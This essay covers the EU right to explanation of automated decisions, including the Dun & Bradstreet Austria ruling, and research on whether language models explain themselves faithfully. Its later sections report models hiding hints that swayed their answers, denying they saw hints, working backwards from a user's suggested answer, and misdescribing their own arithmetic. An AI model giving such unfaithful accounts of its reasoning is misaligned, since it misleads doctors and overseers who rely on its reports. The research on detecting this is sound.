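In the EU, people can legally demand an explanation of some automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court set out what that explanation must contain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman known in the proceedings as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

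The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts how hard it was for CK to find out why she had been refused. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK only a score and a comment that certain socio-demographic data about her had equal weight in it. The score showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since losing. She challenged that decision before an administrative court in Vienna, which in 2022 asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

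The Vienna court had already consulted an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year.

### What the company has to explain

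The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges compared translations to work out what this means. "Meaningful" is "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Spanish, and the judges decided that these meanings complement one another. The Czech and Polish words for "logic" can be translated as "procedure" and "principles", and the ruling uses both. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

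The main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. The judges therefore described a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. The first part calls for something close to a global explanation and the second for a local one.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because the person would not find either one concise and intelligible. Much of the expert's list therefore does not meet it. The standard doesn't forbid a company from disclosing its formula, and one as short as the lender's might well be intelligible enough. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

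The words "actually applied" are important for CK because they require the company's explanation to be faithful. If the assessment that the operator received differed from the equal weighting she had heard about, the company has to explain the difference.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017, but it only permits a national court to accept such an explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is worded just as cautiously and says that this "could in particular be appropriate".

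A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. They did not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna.

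### Two newer EU rights and the American notices

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores that another company acts on. But the right may still not cover a lender's decision if its staff seriously weigh the score against other evidence. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which people take part.

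| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
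| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has significant effects that the person considers harmful | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |

The provision on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives refused borrowers the most rights, including the right to put their view to the lender and to ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The provision might not have helped CK, because the directive generally doesn't treat a contract as credit when the customer pays for a service in instalments as it is supplied.

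Article 86 of the AI Act focuses less on the model's logic than on how its output was used. If a bank employee refused a loan after seeing a low score, the "main elements of the decision" could include the employee's own reasons. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, and only to systems on one of the Act's high-risk lists. That list includes credit scoring and recruitment. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under a different provision, so many of the clinical models discussed earlier would fall outside Article 86.

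Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act from Article 86, so postponing them does not necessarily delay the right to an explanation, but a company might argue that people cannot use the right until the duties apply.

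The United States has no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars that barred lenders from claiming that their models were too complex to explain. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons. Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest two months later, so states can still pursue lenders over vague notices. New York City requires bias audits and notices for automated hiring tools. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require explanations of consequential decisions.

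### Whether a counterfactual meets the Court's standard

The judges want people to understand which of their data went into the decision. Telling them the smallest change that would have reversed it is often not enough. A refused applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with an income of 38" learns that the lender used income, but not that it also used missed payments.

The judges' own suggestion is broader. A company could describe "the extent to which a variation" in each piece of data would have mattered. The other applicant from the start has an income of 10 and three missed payments. The lender could explain that an income of 42 would have been enough, while even a perfect payment record would not.

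It still doesn't state a principle. The informativeness theorems show that someone who knows nothing about how irregular a model is can't infer from such examples how it treats other cases. Ranges and a sentence on what the lender is trying to predict would help. So a single smallest change probably falls short of the standard, but an account that covers every feature the model used could meet it.

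A counterfactual could also have been useless to CK. If the company had calculated it from the score it gave her, it would have indicated that she didn't need to change anything. To be useful, it had to be calculated from the assessment that led to the refusal.

### Changing the next decision or the last one

The right exists so that people can contest decisions, but a clear explanation may still not help them do so. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine how much counterfactuals help, beginning by separating contestability from justification and recourse.

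Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. That depends on how reliable and fair the model is for everyone it affects. Developers and institutions have to provide the evidence, because an ordinary applicant can't be expected to run the tests. Recourse helps one person decide what to do next. An applicant who asks what to change assumes that the refusal was sound and that the lender's advice is honest.

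Someone who contests a refusal assumes that it was mistaken or unfair and wants the lender to reverse it. Huang and Grote define contestability as having information on which to base that demand. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, so that the lender ought to review the decision. But the lender may prefer that the applicant never finds such information, because a mistake can damage trust in the lender or make it liable.

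One counterfactual will seldom serve both recourse and contestability, because advice limited to what people can change may leave out the best grounds for a complaint, as in the law-student example.

### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even though its change is not the smallest. What counts as small depends on a contestable choice of how to measure distance, and the employer should not have used his race.

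Finding such a counterfactual may take several attempts. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of changes to three yes-or-no traits takes seven runs of the model, and checking ten traits takes 1,023.

EU law adds a further obstacle, which Huang and Grote don't discuss. The GDPR largely forbids automated decisions based on ethnicity, so a lawful model will usually have no ethnicity input to change. An applicant would have to change a proxy, such as a postcode, and then argue that the postcode stands in for ethnicity.

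Sometimes the person needs outside knowledge too. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. His complaint depends on whether a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

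The model may also have learned a pattern that is generally sound but doesn't apply to this person. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not have had this rating if he ate meat. Vegans often get less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The counterfactual lets him identify the pattern to challenge, if he knows enough medicine to see why it fails. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, though, so the model's prediction could be right even if its reason is wrong for Yaojun.

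Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data or a faulty calculation. Suppose Aisha pays 900 euros a month towards her debts out of an income of 3,000, which is 30 percent. Her bank accepts up to 36 percent, but it refuses her a mortgage because a clerk typed 1,200 instead of 900, making it 40 percent. If the bank tells her it would have accepted anything up to 36 percent, she will know something is wrong. But it might just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have helped, and she would learn nothing about the mistake.

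Huang and Grote's remedy is to show people their records, which the GDPR already gives them a separate right to access. That would reveal the clerk's mistake but might not reveal a mistake in the formula. If the record correctly shows 900 but the bank's program counts a loan of 300 twice, Aisha would also need to see the calculated 40 percent.

A model can also predict the wrong thing. In one well-known case, a model used health costs as a measure of health needs, although the two can differ. Huang and Grote treat this as a question of justification. A counterfactual would accurately show what would have raised a patient's predicted costs, but the patient could not tell from it that costs were a poor target. The people who build and approve a model have to check its target before anyone uses it.

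### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Since nobody can know in advance which counterfactual will help, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose. An applicant could change entries in their record and rerun the model a limited number of times. Kenji could see whether changing his race changes the decision, and Behm could do the same with his personality test. A lender could then no longer decide alone which true explanation an applicant receives.

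The limit exists because each answer reveals something about the model, and perhaps about the people in its training data. How much it reveals depends on the model and on what the lender returns. If the refused applicant knew the score was a weighted sum of income and missed payments, a single query that returned a new score would reveal the entire formula. If the lender returned only "approved" or "refused", the applicant would need five queries to find the required income to the nearest thousand between 30,000 and 62,000.

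People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who has all the facts about their own life but can't tell which ones matter. They suggest providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier complaints, and publishing summaries of the features the model relies on most. This makes counterfactuals much more expensive than their supporters had hoped. Huang and Grote accept that cost and privacy may count against the plan, and don't say how many queries would be enough.

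Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right to test a system with altered inputs. Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes from 19 countries. Among those that had ended, people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who had obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns against reading this as cause and effect, since stronger cases may also be the ones in which people get evidence. The coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which already favours those with a good case. Even with full access, six cases against online platforms failed because American law shielded the platforms from liability.

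### A mistake somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that standard explanations can overturn decisions at all, and they give a formal argument. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold τ. Let x be an applicant's true features and p(x) the true chance of repayment for people with those features. By its own standard, the bank should

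approve if p(x) > τ

But it knows neither quantity exactly. It has an estimate p̂ from its model and a record x̃ that may contain errors, so what it actually does is

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Suppose a bank lends to applicants who have at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. If its model estimates 75 percent for an applicant whose true chance is 85 percent, the bank breaks its own standard by refusing the loan. If an applicant whose true chance is 75 percent would have repaid, refusing them is also a mistake about that person, although the bank followed its standard correctly.

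Now suppose the lender refuses someone with an income of 37.9 and tells them that 38 would have been enough. If people this similar should get the same decision, the lender is wrong about either the applicant or an otherwise identical person with an income of 38. The counterfactual can't show that the refusal is the mistake, because the lender may have been right to refuse the applicant and should have refused the other person too. Similar people don't always deserve the same decision, however. A bank can properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

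Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and anchors. They consider a nearby mistake very weak grounds for reversing a decision, since most models are wrong somewhere. Their argument doesn't apply to Kenji's complaint, because they set discrimination aside and ask only whether the bank has judged repayment correctly. Kenji objects that the employer's decision depended on his race, and the counterfactual shows that it did.

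They recommend other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between models that are equally accurate overall. Such models can disagree about a particular person because of arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start it. Suppose a bank trains ten such models, and four approve an applicant while six refuse. Six are wrong if approval is correct and four are wrong if refusal is correct, so at least 40 percent of the models are wrong about this applicant.

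That would give the applicant a good reason to ask for a second look. But the 40 percent is an error rate for the bank's way of building models, so it doesn't show whether this refusal was an error. They find a similar weakness in counterfactuals.

Proving that the data is wrong gives an applicant a stronger case. Suppose the refused applicant can show that the two missed payments belong to somebody with the same name. Running the model on the corrected record gives a score of 15, so the lender would have to approve the loan or doubt its own model. To make such tests possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to run the model on inputs of their choice. The answer to such a query is also a counterfactual, but unlike with the usual kind, the applicant chooses the change, and does so because it makes the record accurate.

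People can also bring evidence that the model did not use. If a program flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. Yaojun's diagnosis is also such evidence if the model has no input for it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions never become less accurate on average when they are based on more evidence. But a bank's or school's actual model usually cannot use the new evidence, so a person has to judge it.

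Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence, and that explanations like LIME or a counterfactual should not count as an adequate effort to comply with it. The second claim seems to conflict with the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case. But the judges were describing an explanation that a person could understand, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would oblige a bank to change its decision, which is a stricter standard.

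### Whether people have a right to an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether people are owed explanations, apart from what the law requires. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Vredenburgh argues that they are. She starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He could not follow rules he didn't know or defend himself against an accusation he never heard.

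People therefore have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the welfare system or the credit market. The interest supports a right only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

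The explanations she has in mind describe the general rules and give the reasons for them, rather than offering counterfactuals about a model. For people making plans, they also describe what tends to cause outcomes such as repayment. The lender would have to say why it counts missed payments against people and why it set the cut-off at 15.

An Australian case shows how general information about how a system works can help individuals. The government used a program to detect overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned about 1,000 every fortnight, including fortnights when they properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without an explanation of their own case.

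Vredenburgh recognises that many people couldn't use even a good explanation. Behm's complaint to the American employment regulator came about because his father was a retired lawyer. She therefore includes free experts and advocates in the right, and Huang and Grote took their idea of case workers from this. When the stakes are high and the decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that nobody can understand how to comply with them.

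Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can provide the ones people need. An explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, which may be impossible for a complex system. Often that isn't enough. An applicant who hears that a bank refused a mortgage because of a short loan history may want to know why loan history matters. It might indicate how responsibly someone borrows, or it might just be a sign of wealth. That is a question about reasons, and Taylor thinks asking a machine for its reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor also argues that a right to such explanations would demand far more openness from banks, hospitals and governments than anyone demanded when people made the decisions.

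Taylor would instead judge systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the system works internally.

The first of these objections looks too pessimistic, since however complex a model is, anyone who can run it twice with different inputs can find some of the features that made a difference. The point about reasons is right for the machine, but people chose what the model predicts and where to put the cut-off, and they can be asked why. Taylor replies that companies usually keep their reasons secret, which seems more like an argument for a legal right than against one. As for cost, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals for decades, though the Earnest case suggests how uninformative those reasons can be.

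Outcomes are better evidence than explanations for some purposes. In Amsterdam, counts of wrong flags revealed a bias that no explanation of a single score could have shown. But a bank could have excellent outcomes overall and still refuse Aisha because of a typing error. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They argue that it is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision about one person was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered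 to support a right.

It is hard to know how rare such cases are, because people who never learn the reasons for a decision seldom discover that it was wrong. CK had reason to suspect a mistake only because the company had sent her a good score that didn't fit the refusal.

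## Language models that explain their own answers

CK spent years trying to get an explanation from a credit agency, but a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces a fluent reply within seconds when asked why it gave an answer. It generates that reply the way it generates all its text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and nothing forces the reply to match the calculations behind the answer. The reply may describe those calculations accurately, or it may only resemble what people usually write when they explain such an answer.

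### Counterfactuals the model has not tried out

Suppose a language model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have changed the prediction to low risk, and the model answers that a pressure of 110 would have. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use this example in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* to introduce a test of such answers. The language model gives its answer without first being run on the altered case, whereas a lender's search program runs the lender's model on each altered application before recommending a change.

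Mayne and colleagues call the counterfactual valid if the model changes its prediction when given the altered record in a new session, where its earlier prediction can't influence the result. The counterfactual is minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the prediction. If a pressure of 128 would have been enough, 110 is valid but not minimal, and the doctor will think the patient is further from the threshold than they are.

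To measure this, the researchers needed to know where each model's predictions flip. They built three small datasets that contain every combination of values for two to four features. The one for heart disease has 1,936 imaginary patients who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Seven language models made a prediction for every case. The researchers then asked each model for a counterfactual for every case, and used the model's own predictions to find the nearest case that would have changed the outcome.

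They measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. In the house-price data, bedrooms range from 1 to 5, bathrooms and floors from 1 to 4, and area from 500 to 10,000 square feet. If a house has three bedrooms, two bathrooms, one floor and 3,000 square feet, and one more bathroom would push the model's prediction above $1.5 million, that change has a distance of (1/3) / 4, or about 0.08. If the model instead proposes the largest possible house, the distance is 0.73, so the answer overshoots by about 0.64.

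OpenAI's model o3 proposed the largest possible house in 46 percent of the cases where it had to raise the predicted price. All of its answers were valid when the researchers asked for any counterfactual, but only about 40 percent were valid when they asked for the smallest change. The table shows how far o3's valid answers overshot on average and how often it found the nearest counterfactual.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
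|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, asked freely | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Overshoot, asked for the smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Found the nearest, asked freely | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Found the nearest, asked for the smallest change | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The other models showed the same trade-off. On the income data, average validity across all seven fell from 97 to 36 percent when the researchers asked for minimal changes. The second kind of failure is worse for a doctor, because an exaggerated counterfactual is at least true of the model, while a reply that 130 would have been enough is false if the model still predicts high risk at 130.

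Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Rewording the question 50 times barely changed one model's predictions, and o3 always picked the closest of four houses when asked to compare distances. They also read 30 samples of the reasoning that another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote before answering. That model measured distances correctly but discussed the predictions as if a different model had made them, and did not try to work out its own prediction. Instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

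The datasets are tiny and newer models may do better, though the more capable models in this test had no clear advantage. A hospital could also check every proposed change in a new session, or use a search program to find the counterfactual and the language model only to put it into words. Either approach works for a table of four features, but a page of clinical notes can be edited in a practically unlimited number of ways, so nobody can confirm that a change is the smallest.

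### Reasons for one answer and conditions for another

A doctor might ask which findings led a model to its diagnosis, or which finding would have led it to a different one. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi argue in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that these questions test different abilities. A rationale is faithful if it gives facts that really support the model's current answer, while a counterfactual is valid if it describes a realistic change that would make another answer right. Other papers use these terms differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calls a counterfactual faithful if it flips the model's own prediction, whereas Mayne and colleagues call such a counterfactual valid.

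Purkayastha and colleagues gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model had answered, it had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified other option correct, and then answer the changed case. One question asked for the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man who weighs 50 kilograms:

60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

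The target dose was 3,000 units. MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed the man's weight to 100 kilograms, which gives exactly that dose. GPT-4o mini did worse with a young man who had an inflamed bowel. It changed the patient's sex to female, but its answer stayed the same.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In 57 percent of the failures, the change was reasonable but didn't switch the answer to the target. In 26 percent, the model changed more than it needed to, and in most of the rest it restated the target without changing the clinical facts.

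The same researchers tested rationales in a companion paper with the same models and questions. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer. The two papers' results line up like this:

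| Model | Correct answers | Cited concepts that changed the answer when removed | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87% | 23% | 63% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 25% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 72% | 28% | 11% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55% | 28% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the best score for rationales and the worst for counterfactuals, which supports treating the two as separate. However, both columns are imperfect measurements. The target in the counterfactual test was the first option the model hadn't chosen, and some wrong options may fit only a very different patient. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged whether most of the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked its judgments.

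Results from the test of rationales can also be hard to interpret. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21 percent) than when it was wrong (40 percent). They suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a clear-cut case often contains several findings pointing to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Similarly, the applicant with both a short contract and the wrong ethnicity would still have been refused if only one of these had been different. A model that is unsure may also change its answer after almost any edit. When the researchers repeated the original questions ten times, the models gave the same answer in only about 88 percent of runs on average, so some of the changes after a removal were probably due to chance.

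### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more trustworthy than a justification written afterwards, because the answer can depend on reasoning that comes before it. Researchers commonly check this reasoning by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, and picking out the cases where the model switches to that answer. In those cases the hint changed the answer, so a complete explanation would mention it.

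In the best-known early experiment, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always came in the same position, and the models learned to favour that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent when the favoured position held a wrong answer. The models wrote detailed arguments for those wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

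In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Some models denied seeing a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) quotes one such reply, "I don't see any hints in this question", from work on models whose answers the hint had demonstrably influenced.

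In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the test to medicine, using 100 exam questions and three commercial models. Putting the correct answer at B in every example no longer had much effect, and the models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time. But when told plainly that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74 percent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly.

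ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the wrong hint. Claude mentioned it in 51 percent of cases, but it followed wrong hints about as often as the others. All three models now have successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

A family doctor's referral letter to a hospital can contain this kind of hint, such as "probably gallstones" after a description of a patient's stomach pain. If a model adopts that suggestion and then argues for it from the symptoms alone, the specialist may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

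When a hint changes a model's answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, that reasoning is incomplete, though what it does include may still have contributed to the answer. Even when the hint does appear, other factors that affected the answer may be missing.

The rates also depend on how researchers count. Afolabi and colleagues searched for phrases that refer to the hint, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements. *Lie to Me* (2026) has other language models judge whether the reasoning relies on the hint, and a mention that only dismisses it doesn't count. These judges receive only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they would miss any later acknowledgement. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

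Reasoning models often produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of 12 models, found that models acknowledged a hint at different rates in the two texts. A doctor who sees only the answer therefore can't assume that it includes every influence mentioned in the thinking text.

### When the model needs its written steps

Afolabi and colleagues also tested the individual steps of the reasoning. The models had to support each step with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers also say that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but their figures show that overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, by 1 to 5 percentage points. They compared the share of wrong answers that a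 deletion corrected with the share of correct answers that a deletion spoiled, even though there were far fewer wrong answers than correct ones, and only eight for ChatGPT.

The 10 percent figure has the same weakness as Bolla and colleagues' result. The opposite result would also be inconclusive. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a changed output doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

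Written reasoning is probably more faithful when a problem is too hard to solve without it. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper uses the lines they write down, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that models also depend on their written steps in difficult tasks. The models in the medical tests answered most exam questions correctly, so they may not have needed the steps. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered more on harder questions, but only 23 questions counted as hard, and the effect may just reflect the models being less sure of those answers.

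A model's written reasoning may not include all the computation behind its answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models do better when meaningless filler comes before the answer. On one of two tasks, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 51.0 to 61.7 percent. The filler contains no reasoning, so the extra computation must have happened inside the model. GPT-5.2 improved slightly on one task and did slightly worse on the other, so the ability to benefit from filler varies between models.

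Researchers who build medical systems often overlook these problems. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought, the latest from June 2025. About 22 percent made a central claim that relied on the written reasoning being faithful. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 (40 percent) made such a claim.

### Tracing one answer through the model

Researchers can also look for the explanation in the model's calculations. A model performs billions of these for every word it writes (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025), so nobody can simply read them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues developed a way to follow some of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

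A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million internal features, only a few of which are active at any moment. These features are patterns inside the model that often correspond to one concept, unlike inputs such as a patient's age. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most.

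For a particular prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature pushes other features and the next word up or down, which gives a graph of causes running from the prompt to the answer. They remove weak connections and group related features by hand. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, so the graph is only a hypothesis. To test it, they suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

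One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it answered visual disturbances. According to the graph, the woman's condition activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual disturbances. Features for a competing diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disease, were also active.

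When the researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became a question about reduced appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is much stronger evidence than a fluent rationale, because changing the supposed cause inside the model changed the answer in a way that made medical sense.

The same method can show when a model's explanation of its own answer is wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another used something like a memorised table to get the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

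In another test, the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. The graph shows that the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then writing that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new number. When they replaced the cosine with an easy square root, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. Its written reasoning was faithful only in the square root case, though the written reasoning in both cases could look equally careful to a reader.

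### How much tracing can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Their published examples are successes, so they don't show how well the method would work on a typical patient.

The preeclampsia case was also a textbook one. Another prompt, less clear-cut, described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, and the model gave sensible written reasons for asking it. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses against each other.

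One gap was that the graphs didn't explain attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model draws on. In the cosine example, they couldn't show why the model used the user's answer at all. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a list of the company's research in this field, includes a July 2025 method that adds attention to the graphs. Another entry from that month studies how the substitute can go wrong by reproducing the model's behaviour through a different mechanism.

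In October 2025, Anthropic also published evidence that language models can observe their own internal states to some extent. If that ability became reliable, a model's account of its own answer would deserve more trust. For now, the mistaken account of 36 + 59 is a reason to check such accounts.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets others trace models whose weights are public, along with a website for exploring the resulting graphs. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the more detailed methods of this kind as resource-intensive and hard to scale.

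### What a clinician can do with each

A doctor can read a written rationale in seconds. In the preeclampsia case, the model's rationale was that the woman's condition strongly suggested preeclampsia and that disturbed vision would be a warning sign. The graph supports this rationale. It also shows that pregnancy had more influence than blood pressure and that the model also represented a second diagnosis, but the doctor would need someone else to produce the graph and label its parts. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't produce a graph because it has no access to the weights.

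The written rationale is still useful if the doctor treats it as a medical argument and not as a report of what happened inside the model. She can check whether the woman's blood pressure is high and whether these symptoms fit preeclampsia, and she can do both even if the rationale is unfaithful. A tested mechanism can't replace these checks, because a model can reach the diagnosis through the steps the graph shows and still be wrong about the patient.

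Patients are less able to judge the argument. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors rated some models clearly higher than others, but the laypeople gave them all similar ratings. The ChatGPT replies that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

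The doctor can't tell from the argument whether something else produced the answer, such as the guess in the referral letter. She can test that without seeing inside the model, by changing the input and asking again. Purkayastha and colleagues ran a large test of this kind by adding a sentence about race and sex to each exam question, and 20 percent of the answers changed. But answers in such a test can also change for other reasons. Every added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 unless the program recognised another age in the question, so one case began with a 45-year-old white man and continued with a 25-year-old woman. Some answers would also have changed if the researchers had just repeated the question.

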